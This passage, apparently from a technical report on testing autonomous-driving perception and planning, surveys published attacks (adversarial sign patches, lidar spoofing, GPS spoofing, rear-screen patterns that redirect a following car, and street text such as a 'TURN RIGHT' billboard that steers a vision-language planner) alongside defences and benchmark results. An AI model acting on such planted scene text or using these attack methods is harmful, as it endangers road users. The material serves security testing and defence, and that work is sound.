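PARAPET gives an alteration a high score if the car misses the sign and no warning comes, a moderate score if the warning comes too late for safe braking, and a low score if the alteration causes an unnecessary warning. Alterations that people are less likely to notice also score higher. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 28 metres before braking, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 14 metres. A useful warning must therefore come at least 42 metres before the stop line. At that distance, the sign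 is only about 18 pixels wide.

After 100 initial simulations, a search ran 150 more, choosing each new alteration based on earlier results. It found none that defeated the protection. The 250 simulations took about an hour each, or more than ten days in total. The result is modest evidence of safety, because testing every combination of just three values for each of the five parameters would take 243 simulations, and an attacker could run many at once.

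For some alterations, the protection scored no better than a dummy that never gives a warning. A fixed test set of only these alterations would have shown no difference between the two, so Molina-Markham and colleagues recommend a new search for alterations for each protection. They also printed three of the altered signs and tested them with a real vehicle in a car park. The scores differed from the simulated ones (in one case, 0.82 instead of 0.68), but the three signs ranked in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

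The two detectors share a camera, so a pattern designed to fool both might succeed. The pattern would not affect the map, but the map may not include a temporary stop sign.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector (RP2, SIB and FTE) and developed each attack on two public networks. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, which gives 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign. They tried each combination three times.

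| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition and worked in all three runs. The method with the best laboratory record failed on every car tested. The two columns also measure different things, since laboratory studies usually measure the share of images or distances at which the detector misses the sign, while the tests on commercial cars measured whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it.

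Part of the gap may come from the cars' memory of signs they have already detected. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect the sign. If the attack works with probability s at each of m independent moments, the sign stays hidden with probability s^m, which is about 35% for s = 0.9 and m = 10. When they took memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network.

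The same memory makes false signs more dangerous, because a single mistaken detection is enough to store the sign. If a false sign has a 10% chance of fooling the detector at each of ten independent moments, it has a 65% chance of entering memory. Tracking over time is a good defence against hiding attacks, but a car also needs to check new detections, for example against a map or by requiring the sign to appear in several images.

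Memory cannot explain all of the results. The one car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that failed twice did remember them. Differences between the public and commercial networks probably also matter, and speed may too. The tests took place at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 50 km/h it takes 3.6 seconds and has far fewer chances to detect the sign.

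Academic tests often use simpler systems. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car travelling at 85 km/h stopped for a normal stop sign but drove past an altered one. The car braked only when its detector's confidence passed a threshold, so fooling the detector was enough to prevent braking.

### Patches that redirect a planner

Sun and colleagues tested an attack in which a car shows changing patterns on a rear screen to lead the car behind to a different destination while it continues to obey traffic rules. The attack diverted the car behind on 34 of 39 routes (87%) in the CARLA simulator. The team tested the attack against two end-to-end driving models, SimLingo and TCP, and on a small physical car.

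The attacker changes the pattern in response to the victim's behaviour, so epsilon varies over time, as epsilon(t), and depends on how the victim drives. An open-loop test with recorded images would miss this feedback. A cost function that counts only collisions and traffic violations would also miss the attack, because the car drives normally to the wrong place. A natural defence is to compare the car's position with its intended route and stop if the two keep diverging. The result comes from simulation and a model car, so it does not give a success rate for robotaxis, which may have such checks.

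Other attacks target planners built on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested an attack meant to make GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, report a speed-limit sign that was not there. The attack succeeded on 35 of 100 images, compared with 30 for an earlier method. That difference is too small to show that the new method is better, but both rates are high enough to matter.

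Tests of adversarial attacks on driving systems also need runs without an attack. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), the driver-assistance software OpenPilot crashed in one of six scenarios even with no attack, when the car ahead braked abruptly on a curve.

### Projected and dazzling light

Projected light adds a pattern g to the scene, such as the image of a person on the road. In raw pixel values, the resulting image is clip(x + epsilon × g, 0, 255) with epsilon ≥ 0, so the attacker can brighten a surface but not darken it. Daylight strongly limits the attack because it reduces the pattern's contrast. If sunlight lights a road to 30,000 lux and a projector adds 300, the pattern is 1% brighter than its surroundings. On a street lit to 10 lux, the same projector makes the pattern 31 times as bright as the road around it.

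A lidar can reveal that a person is only a projected image, because it measures a flat road where the camera records a figure. Tracking over time helps against brief flashes, since a real pedestrian appears in more than one frame. Neither check recovers the image detail lost when a bright light is aimed at the lens. The effect is much like that of low sun, so the car needs another sensor or has to slow down.

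Lights can also disrupt perception without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) examines driver-assistance systems whose perception degrades under emergency vehicle lights. The car receives the same input whether the lights belong to an ambulance or an attacker.

### False and missing lidar returns

An attacker can cause crosstalk on purpose, because a basic lidar cannot distinguish another laser's light from its own echo. The extra light can add false points or drown out real ones. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured these effects on nine lidars and wrote the position of a false point as

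x′ = x + (a + b + c) × g(x).

Here x is the position the attacker wants, and g(x) is the direction from the scanner to x, because false points can shift only along the beam. The error b varies from point to point, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The error c moves the whole false object between scans, with a standard deviation of 35 centimetres. The error a arises because many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses. If the attacker misjudges the timing by 10 nanoseconds, the point moves by 1.5 metres.

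Random lidar timing is an effective defence against false objects. In simulated tests on five detectors, attacks that inserted a false car succeeded 80% to 100% of the time without random timing. The average success rate for each detector fell to between 16% and 34% with the timing variation of five newer lidars.

The PointPillars detector detected the false car 10% of the time on average after training on data from Baidu's Apollo project, but 100% of the time after training on nuScenes. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten lidar points. This helps with the nuScenes lidar, which returns few points from a distant car, but it also allows a scattered, badly formed false car to pass as real.

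Another defence is signal authentication, in which some lidars give their pulses a signature, or fingerprint, and reject echoes that lack it. With signatures as complex as those in current use, this lowered the success of attacks that create false objects by only about 3% on average. Manufacturers introduced the feature to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and stronger signatures may need more laser power than is safe for people's eyes. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip built from the start to resist attackers who may know its design but cannot predict the random settings of each pulse.

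Mirrors bypass authentication because the false echo is the lidar's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested them at low speed in clear, dry weather and proposed a thermal camera as a check.

Missing lidar points are harder to prevent than false ones. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 security conference paper, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a car with a lidar past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h while a roadside device interfered with the sensor. With a newer lidar that varies its timing, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. At 60 km/h, braking alone takes about 20 metres on a dry road, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at that distance cannot stop in time.

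For a lidar with fingerprinting, the attack's effect depends on distance. Between 50 and 70 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without interference and never did under attack. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack had a 50% success rate at 60 km/h, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without interference, so there is no sign that the attack made detection worse at that distance.

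The same team also attacked a self-driving test vehicle running the open-source software Autoware.ai. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car. In another test, a false wall made it stop on an empty road. The vehicle used an older lidar and travelled at no more than 5 km/h in the crash test, so these results do not show how a robotaxi with cameras and radar would respond. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes industry practice against lidar attacks as already relatively mature, which is hard to accept given these results.

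*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces how missing lidar points can lead to a collision. The interference has to be almost continuous and affect objects close to the car, and the car has to rely mainly on its lidar. Checking sensors against each other can prevent the collision, depending on the rule for combining them. If the car brakes when either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, hiding the obstacle from the lidar alone does not prevent braking, but a false wall can still stop the car. If both sensors have to agree, the false wall fails but the hiding attack works. With radar as a third sensor, a majority rule can tolerate one sensor that reports a false obstacle or misses a real one, provided that the other two can detect the real one.

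Heavy interference leaves a distinctive random pattern in the LiDAR scan. Sato and colleagues recommend that cars detect this pattern and slow down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) instead tries to recover the real scene from the full record of the returning light. If false points distort the car's estimate of its own position, inertial sensors can be used to check that estimate. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), this check suppressed sudden position errors, but its best setting was hard to choose for an unknown route.

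### False satellite positions

Jamming drowns out satellite signals and causes an outage like the one in a tunnel. Spoofing supplies false signals, so the receiver reports a wrong position. In this case, epsilon is a path of position errors that the sender controls. The airline association IATA considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may get no warning.

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures come from data that aircraft record automatically. They do not yet measure spoofing, so the small rise in 2025 does not mean that interference as a whole has levelled off. Incident reports rose by 67% for jamming and 193% for spoofing between 2023 and 2025, according to Creamer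 Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026), though some of that rise may reflect more diligent reporting.

Pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of the interference that monitoring detected, according to slides from a September 2026 workshop of the UN's aviation body, ICAO (2026). When interference affected around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands in November 2026, seven that were due to land at Schiphol reported it, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). All landed safely using other navigation systems. Air traffic control thinks jamming was the likely cause but has not confirmed it.

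The trend also varies by region. Latvia recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but the 848 cases from January to October 2026 were 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, nevertheless revised its bulletin in July 2026 to address increasingly severe and sophisticated interference.

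Aircraft cope with false satellite signals because crews can compare the satellite position with ground beacons, inertial sensors and air traffic control. This works only if the other systems are independent of the satellite signal. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes false signals that spread to aircraft clocks and weather radar and set off terrain warnings at safe altitudes. Pilots who hear many false warnings may stop trusting real ones.

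For the Zoe, an inertial check catches sudden jumps better than slow drift. With the acceleration bias from the section on sensor error, the inertial position is wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds, so the check cannot reliably detect a smaller satellite error over that time. An error of that size is enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Comparing lidar scans or camera images with a stored map is a better defence, because the error in that method does not grow with time. Engineers should therefore test the car against slowly growing position errors as well as jumps.

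### Misleading text in the scene

A planner built on a vision-language model may treat words in the street as instructions. In this attack, epsilon is a short piece of text and its position. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested such a model on edited street images, with an instruction to drive ahead. A billboard with the words "TURN RIGHT" made it choose to turn right. In another image, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. Deleting all text from the images would be a poor defence, because some of it, such as road signs, is essential.

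The proposed defence checks the text against the rest of the scene. In a third example, a drone had to choose a roof to land on, and the system detected people on the roof indicated by the text and chose another. These examples illustrate the method but do not give a success rate. A car could also check the text against its planned route, since an advertisement is not a valid reason to change it.

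Larger tests suggest that the weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. It also describes a cause in CLIP, a network that many such models use to process images. Parts of CLIP pass information about written words into its summary of the image, so a label can outweigh the appearance of the object it is on. The effect persists in larger versions. The benchmark measured recognition rather than planning, but *CHAI* (2025) used text in the scene to change robotic systems' actions.

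Text can also do harm without changing the model's answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a model reason for longer than it needs to. If a correct decision to brake comes two seconds late, the Zoe travels another 30 metres at 15 metres per second before it starts to slow. Checking the content of the text may not prevent the delay, and the check takes time. A simple safeguard is a deadline after which a separate controller begins to slow the car.

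## Changing semantic attributes of an image

To test whether the Zoe's planner brakes later for a green car than for a grey one, engineers need pairs of images that differ only in the colour of the car ahead. Recordings rarely contain such pairs, because by the time a green car appears in the same spot, the light and the traffic have changed too. Engineers therefore have to edit the images they have.

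Changing a semantic attribute of an image is difficult because there are so many possible edits. LTF, a driving planner used in an experiment below, receives a strip of 1,024 by 256 colour pixels from three cameras, or 786,432 numbers. Changing them all at random only adds grain. Averaging an image of a pedestrian on the left kerb with one of the same pedestrian on the right kerb produces two half-transparent people instead of one person in the middle of the road. A useful epsilon has only a few dimensions, each corresponding to an attribute a person can name, and p_epsilon has to map these to the thousands of pixel changes that follow.

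Engineers can build such a function from a formula, a simulator, a set of example images or a text-guided image editor.

### Formulas on pixels

The simplest p_epsilon takes an image and one or a few numbers, and applies the same arithmetic to every pixel, as the brightness formula does. For example, Robey and colleagues recolour the background of a handwritten digit by replacing every pixel value of 12 or less with the chosen colour and keeping the rest.

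This works because the digits are white on black. In a street photograph, the same rule would also recolour tyres and dark shoes, and a rule that turned blue into green would change the sky along with the car, because such rules use only pixel values and have no information about objects. Engineers can restrict the rule to pixels inside the car's outline, but the car's reflection in a wet road would then keep its old colour.

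### Re-rendering from a scene description

If the scene comes from a simulator, engineers can edit the scene's description instead of the image's pixels. The description lists the objects, materials, lights and cameras. When engineers change one entry, the simulator redraws the image with the correct shadows and reflections. The usual weaknesses are that the image looks simulated and that engineers can vary only what the description contains.

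*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. It changes seven factors in LIBERO, an existing set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket.

| Factor | What changes |
|---|---|
| Camera | Distance (1.01 to 2 times the original), position around the scene (within cones of 15° to 75°) or direction (2° to 10°) |
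| Robot start | The arm's joint positions, by 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, and whether objects cast shadows |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface |
| Layout | Extra objects from a set of 416, or a new position for the target object |
| Noise | Four kinds of blur, and fog |
| Instruction | A language model rewrites it |

The noise factor applies formulas to pixels and, despite its name, includes no electronic noise. The instruction factor leaves the image unchanged and rewords the instruction, in one case describing a plate as "the flat surface used for holding food".

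The team generated 500 variants for each factor in each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, or 14,000 in total. They removed variants that all or most models solved, which left 10,030. The tests run in closed loop, and the score is the percentage of tasks the robot completes.

### Results on LIBERO-Plus

Two newer models do better than the early ones. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move, and its training gives extra weight to changes that depend on the robot's own actions. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MCF-Proto, which predicts a local set of axes, chooses a movement relative to them, and converts that movement back to fixed coordinates. The network can therefore represent similar movements in similar ways, such as pulling open two drawers that face different directions.

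| Success rate (%) | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | π0.5 | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.2 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Camera | 13.8 | 56.4 | 23.4 | 75.4 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Robot start | 6.0 | 31.9 | 89.7 | 77.5 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
| Instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| Light | 85.0 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
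| Noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 96.4 |
| Layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 82.1 | 58.4 |

The first two columns are results from 2025. All six models complete at least 94% of the unchanged tasks, so the ordinary benchmark barely distinguishes them. Their weaknesses differ when conditions change. ΔWAM handles almost any starting position of the arm, but it loses more than a third of its success rate when the camera moves and has the lowest rate in the table for changed layouts. Weighted by the number of tasks for each factor, its rates average 82.8%, compared with 85.6% for π0.5. *ΔWAM* ranks its own model first overall, but these rates do not support that ranking.

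These profiles can vary for the same model. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven factors to two-armed robots, ΔWAM had the highest success rate of the models compared when the layout changed (91.3%), but only 19.1% when the camera changed. *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of π0 on LIBERO-Plus in which π0's success rate with a changed camera was 61.0% instead of 13.8%. A gap that large must come from something other than the model's basic design, such as the training or test settings.

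The results also depend on which sensors an edit affects. LIBERO-Plus moves the outside camera, but some robots have a second camera on the wrist. Before LIBERO-Plus removed the easy variants, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks with the outside camera moved, while a version without the wrist camera completed 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera's image, three models completed 43% to 67% of tasks. A good score under a changed viewpoint may therefore mean only that the policy relies on the camera that did not move.

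LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels, based on how four reference models performed rather than on the severity of the change. All four models solved the tasks in level 1, and none solved those in level 5. A small camera movement can therefore be in level 5 if all four models fail on it. A graph of success against these levels does not show how performance falls as epsilon grows, and the four reference models have zero success at level 5 by definition.

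### Learned models of natural variation

Photographs come without a scene description, and there is no exact formula for adding snow to them, so in 2020 Robey and colleagues proposed learning such changes from examples. Their method needs a set of images without the change, such as traffic signs in clear weather, and a set with it, such as traffic signs in snow. The sets can be unpaired, meaning that no sign has to appear in both. The method produces a generator G(x, delta) that turns a clear image x into a snowy one. Delta is a short vector that serves the same purpose as epsilon.

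Training adjusts G until its outputs for random clear images and random values of delta have nearly the same distribution as the real snowy images. The team used an existing architecture, MUNIT. One part of it encodes an image as separate descriptions of its content and conditions, and another part builds an image from the two. Combining the original content with a new delta should keep the sign and change the snow. Delta had eight components, each between 0 and 1.

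They then used G to train classifiers on difficult images, and compared three ways of choosing delta. The first draws k random values and keeps the most harmful one. The second follows the gradient of the loss with respect to delta. The third trains on k random variants without searching. As published, the first method compares total losses over a batch of images, so some images in the chosen batch may get a mild delta.

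In one test, the generator G learned from traffic signs at snow levels 0 and 2, and the classifiers were tested at level 5. The first method reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training, even though ordinary training used labelled images from both lower levels. In haze, the figures were 70.1% and 47.5%. A generator trained to darken signs in one dataset also helped raise accuracy on darkened signs in another dataset from 47.6% to 73.0%. These experiments tested image classification, so they provide no direct evidence about planning.

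The method's main weakness is that training compares whole sets of images. Suppose 30% of the clear images contain a pedestrian but only 10% of the snowy ones do, because fewer people go out in snow. A generator that matched the snowy set exactly would have to remove the pedestrian from at least two thirds of the images that contain one. Even if the snow looked perfect, a test that required the planner to brake for the removed pedestrians would count correct plans as failures. MUNIT separates content from conditions, which discourages such changes but does not rule them out.

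### Text-guided editing

A text-guided editor takes an image and a written instruction and generates a new image that follows the instruction. Many editors start from random noise and refine it step by step, guided by the original image and the text. They need no examples of the particular change because they have learned from very large collections of images. Their typical failure is to also change things the instruction did not mention.

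*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor called Flux to build navdream, a test of driving planners. It took 2,304 scenes from real driving recordings and restyled each in ten ways: heavy rain, heavy snow, dawn, dusk, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, a vintage photograph and a toy-like computer game. With three cameras per scene, this produced 69,120 images and took about 960 GPU-hours, or 50 seconds per image. The edits were meant to change each scene's appearance but keep its geometry, so that the human driver's recorded path would still be a fair reference.

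They divided the styles into five for training and five for testing. The table shows how three planners scored on the five test styles. LTF outputs one path directly, DiffusionDrive refines noisy paths, and GTRS-Dense rates a large fixed set of paths and picks the best. The scores in the table combine several measures of driving, as in the lens-dirt tests.

| Planner | Score on original images | Score on unseen styles | Loss | Loss after training on the other five styles | Loss with frozen DINOv3 |
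|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

DINOv3 is a large image encoder, a network that turns an image into features that other networks use. It was trained on unlabelled images and is frozen, meaning that training the planner does not change it. Planners with this encoder lost almost no performance on the ten styles, none of which they had seen in training.

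Replacing the encoder changes its size, its pretraining and whether it is frozen, so a further experiment varied only the freezing. With a smaller DINOv3, LTF scored 86.4 on the original images whether or not the encoder was frozen. On the altered images, its score fell by 2.2% with the frozen encoder and by 7.5% when the encoder was also trained on driving data. Ordinary training on driving data therefore seems to make the encoder rely on appearance. The larger frozen encoder lost only 1.0%, so size probably helps too.

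Wang and colleagues state that the edits hardly change the geometry, but they do not measure the change. Their results give the claim some indirect support, because the planners with frozen DINOv3 should have lost more than 1% if Flux had often moved lane edges or erased cars. For the Zoe's recordings, engineers could check directly whether the outlines of cars in an edited image still line up with the lidar points.

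### Attributes as a structured list

Testers also have to decide which attributes to change. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) arranges attributes in trees and uses them to test a network against a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres.

In the tree for this requirement, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour. Type branches into truck, bus and sedan, and at most one of these can apply, whereas a background can have both natural and man-made parts. A blank entry stands for unlisted values. The tree must leave out anything the requirement depends on. For example, if the requirement forbids passing a stopped school bus, it no longer applies once the bus is changed into a sedan.

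A test starts with 100 images for which the network meets the requirement. A text-guided editor changes one attribute in each image ten times, which gives 1,000 edited images. A vision-language model then compares the images that cause failures with their originals and describes the differences. The program groups similar descriptions and tests the most common ones separately in the next round. This moved the search from the vehicle in front to its colour, and then to green, blue and teal, although teal was not in the original tree.

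Green vehicles caused failures in 39.7% of tests, blue ones in 11.3% and trucks in 10.5%. The network may have learned to associate green with a green traffic light, but the experiment does not test this. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, a lower rate than for green vehicles in general, so the effect of a colour depends on the type of vehicle.

Mozumder and colleagues say an edit should change only the chosen attribute, cover a range of its values and look realistic, but they measure whether the requirement still applies to the edited image. Automatic checks found that it did for 93.4% of the images on average. The classifiers that did most of the checking were only about 95% to 97% accurate, so the true figure may be higher. If the network had failed on all of the other 6.6%, those failures could explain more than half of the failure rate for blue vehicles, but not the rate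 for green ones.

### Entangled attributes

Two attributes are entangled if an edit to one also changes the other. Some of these changes are correct, since dusk should lengthen shadows and snow should whiten the road. Others come from the generator's training data, such as the disappearing pedestrians in the snow example.

A text prompt can also combine several attributes. The navdream prompt for heavy snow specifies dense flakes, reduced visibility and snow on the ground. If a planner leaves its lane, engineers cannot tell whether the falling flakes or the covered lane markings caused the error. Robey and colleagues similarly linked attributes by combining two generators as G1(G2(x, delta), delta). Both receive the same delta, so a change in the snow, for example, always comes with a particular change in brightness. Giving each generator its own delta would avoid this.

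Simulators separate attributes best, and sometimes separate ones that always occur together in real scenes. LIBERO-Plus, for example, can remove all the shadows while leaving the lamp on. This isolates the effect of shadows but produces an image that no real room would match. Isolating an attribute can therefore make a test less plausible, because a policy that fails only on such images may never fail in use.

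Engineers can measure entanglement by running detectors for many attributes on each image before and after an edit. If an instruction to repaint a car also changes the detected lane edges in 6% of images, those images should not count in the test. Another control is an edit that should leave the image unchanged, such as repainting a grey car grey. If the planner fails on the edited image, the cause is a side effect of the editor, such as slight smoothing. This control would be valuable for SEFAR's driving tests, because the images come from a simulator and the editor is meant to make them look like photographs. When the editor could change the whole background, the network passed as few as 9.7% of tests for one requirement, partly, perhaps, because the overall look of the image changed.

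Even when edits are clean, their effects can combine inside the system under test. Let s00 be the success rate with neither of two changes, s10 and s01 the rates with one change each, and s11 the rate with both. Fei and colleagues define a "compositionality gap", which simplifies to

gap = (s11 × s00 − s10 × s01) / (s00 + s10 + s01 + s11)².

The gap is zero if the effects multiply. For example, before easy variants were removed, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 97.1% with no change, 59.7% with a changed camera and 76.7% with noise. If the effects multiplied, the rate with both changes would be 0.597 × 0.767 / 0.971, or about 47%. A negative gap means the real rate is lower than this prediction. The team ran 2,000 trials for each change and each pair of changes, and the gap was consistently negative. Testing one attribute at a time therefore makes this model look more robust than it is.

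SEFAR tested the requirement that a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection, must not steer left. Changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing a traffic-light pole caused failures in 26.7%, and making both changes caused failures in 51.3%. If the two changes caused failures independently, about 48% of tests would fail, so the results give little support to Mozumder and colleagues' conclusion that combined changes amplify the weakness. Changing the pole is also a doubtful way to test this requirement, because traffic lights usually stand at intersections, where the requirement does not apply.

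### Edits and the right plan

An edited image is a fair test only if the correct plan stays the same or engineers know the new one. Fei and colleagues relied on this condition when they made extra training data by replaying recorded arm movements in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded. Replaying works when the camera moves, because the same movements still complete the task. It is much less likely to work when the arm starts somewhere else. The new data covered every factor except the robot's starting position.

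Retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 such runs raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed start. The success rate with a changed camera was high partly because the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5°.

Edits that should change the plan can expose weaknesses that other edits hide. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, largely ignored its instructions. It still completed about 80% of tasks after a language model had rewritten them, but its success rate fell almost to zero when the instruction changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. In most of the runs examined, the arm went for the original object. With no instruction at all, the model's success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. For the Zoe, engineers should likewise test images in which the pedestrian's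 coat changes colour together with images in which the pedestrian is gone, because a planner that brakes in both, or in neither, is not responding to the pedestrian.

navdream uses the same reference path for every style, even heavy snow, in which a careful driver would slow down. On the unseen styles, GTRS-Dense's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, while its collision-avoidance score fell only from 99.0 to 97.7. Part of its loss therefore comes from driving less far, which is a fault when the image merely looks like an old photograph but could be correct in snow. LTF's loss is more clearly a failure, because its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5. The tests are open loop, so they do not show whether either planner would recover.

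### Why a text prompt is a weak epsilon

To describe the boundary of the tolerated set, engineers need a scale for comparing the sizes of changes. The four methods differ greatly in this respect.

| Method | What epsilon is | Is there a value that returns the original? | Is there an ordered scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | A few numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Re-rendering | Angles, distances, colours, textures | Yes, for a simulated scene | Yes, except for choices such as texture |
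| Learned G(x, delta) | Unnamed numbers, such as the eight in MUNIT | Not in general | Not reliably |
| Text-guided editing | A sentence and a random seed | Not in general | No |

The words "light", "moderate" and "heavy" rank three prompts but don't specify how much they differ. The same prompt can also produce thick snow in one image and a thin covering in another. A planner that passes with "heavy snow" has therefore passed only on the images tested, and engineers cannot conclude that it will pass in all lighter snow. With prompts alone, they can describe the tolerated set only by listing the prompts.

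Blending the original image with the edited one gives a continuous scale of edit strength from 0 to 1. If the editor has kept every object in place, the blend has no double outlines. But a half-strength blend of a snowy image contains half-transparent snowflakes, which differ from lighter snow.

It is better to measure the edited image. If an editor adds fog to one of the Zoe's images, engineers can estimate beta from the remaining contrast of objects whose distances the lidar has measured. They can then sort the edited images by beta and discard those in which near and distant objects give very different estimates.

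## How a shifted input changes the plan

A shifted input causes harm only if it changes what the car does, and usually it does not. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran one object detector on 3,376 of the Zoe's recorded images at two resolutions, one half the other. They passed both lists of detected objects to a simple braking controller. The loss of resolution changed the controller's score in only 273 images, about 8%.

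Where the score did change, the higher resolution led to a worse decision in 34% to 62% of cases across several datasets and controllers. In one case, the detector found a bus that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged its position and the car braked hard unnecessarily. To measure the harm a shift does, engineers therefore have to trace its effects through the whole system, from perception to planning.

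### One shift, step by step

Suppose the Zoe is driving at 15 metres per second towards a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, and fog makes the pedestrian's dark coat barely distinguishable from the wall behind.

The detector gives each possible object a confidence score and discards objects that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.55 stays on the list of detected objects, but a further fall to 0.45 removes the pedestrian. When the score is near the threshold, ordinary image noise can make the detector list the pedestrian in one frame and not in the next.

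A tracker links detections of the same object over time. When a detection is missing, it updates the object's position using its last known speed. If a standing pedestrian steps off the kerb at 1.5 metres per second just as a half-second gap in detections begins, the tracked position is wrong by 0.75 metres when the gap ends. If the tracker deletes objects after one second without a detection, a longer gap removes the pedestrian from the planner's input.

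When the detector finds the pedestrian again, the tracker starts a new track without a history, so it has to calculate the speed from changes in position. If each position has an error of 0.2 metres, the speed calculated from two successive images at 12 per second has an error of about 3.4 metres per second, more than twice walking pace. Using two positions half a second apart reduces the error to about 0.6 metres per second. For the first half second, the prediction module cannot distinguish a person standing still from one walking into the road.

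The table shows what happens if the planner brakes only after it has a reliable track, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 3.5 on a wet one.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | Stops 34 m short | Stops 18 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | 27.5 m | Stops 11 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds | 12.5 m | Hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h |

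On the dry road, the safety margin allows a delay of up to about 2.3 seconds. A cost that counts only collisions stays at zero until the delay exceeds this limit, then jumps. A small increase in fog can therefore have no effect at one density and cause a crash at another.

### Gaps, flicker and changing labels

The tracker fills short gaps in detection, so the length of a gap matters more than the total number of missed detections. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examined a car that follows another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

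In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Nine misses in a row would be very rare if each were independent, but fog, mud and permanent sensor faults affect successive frames in the same way.

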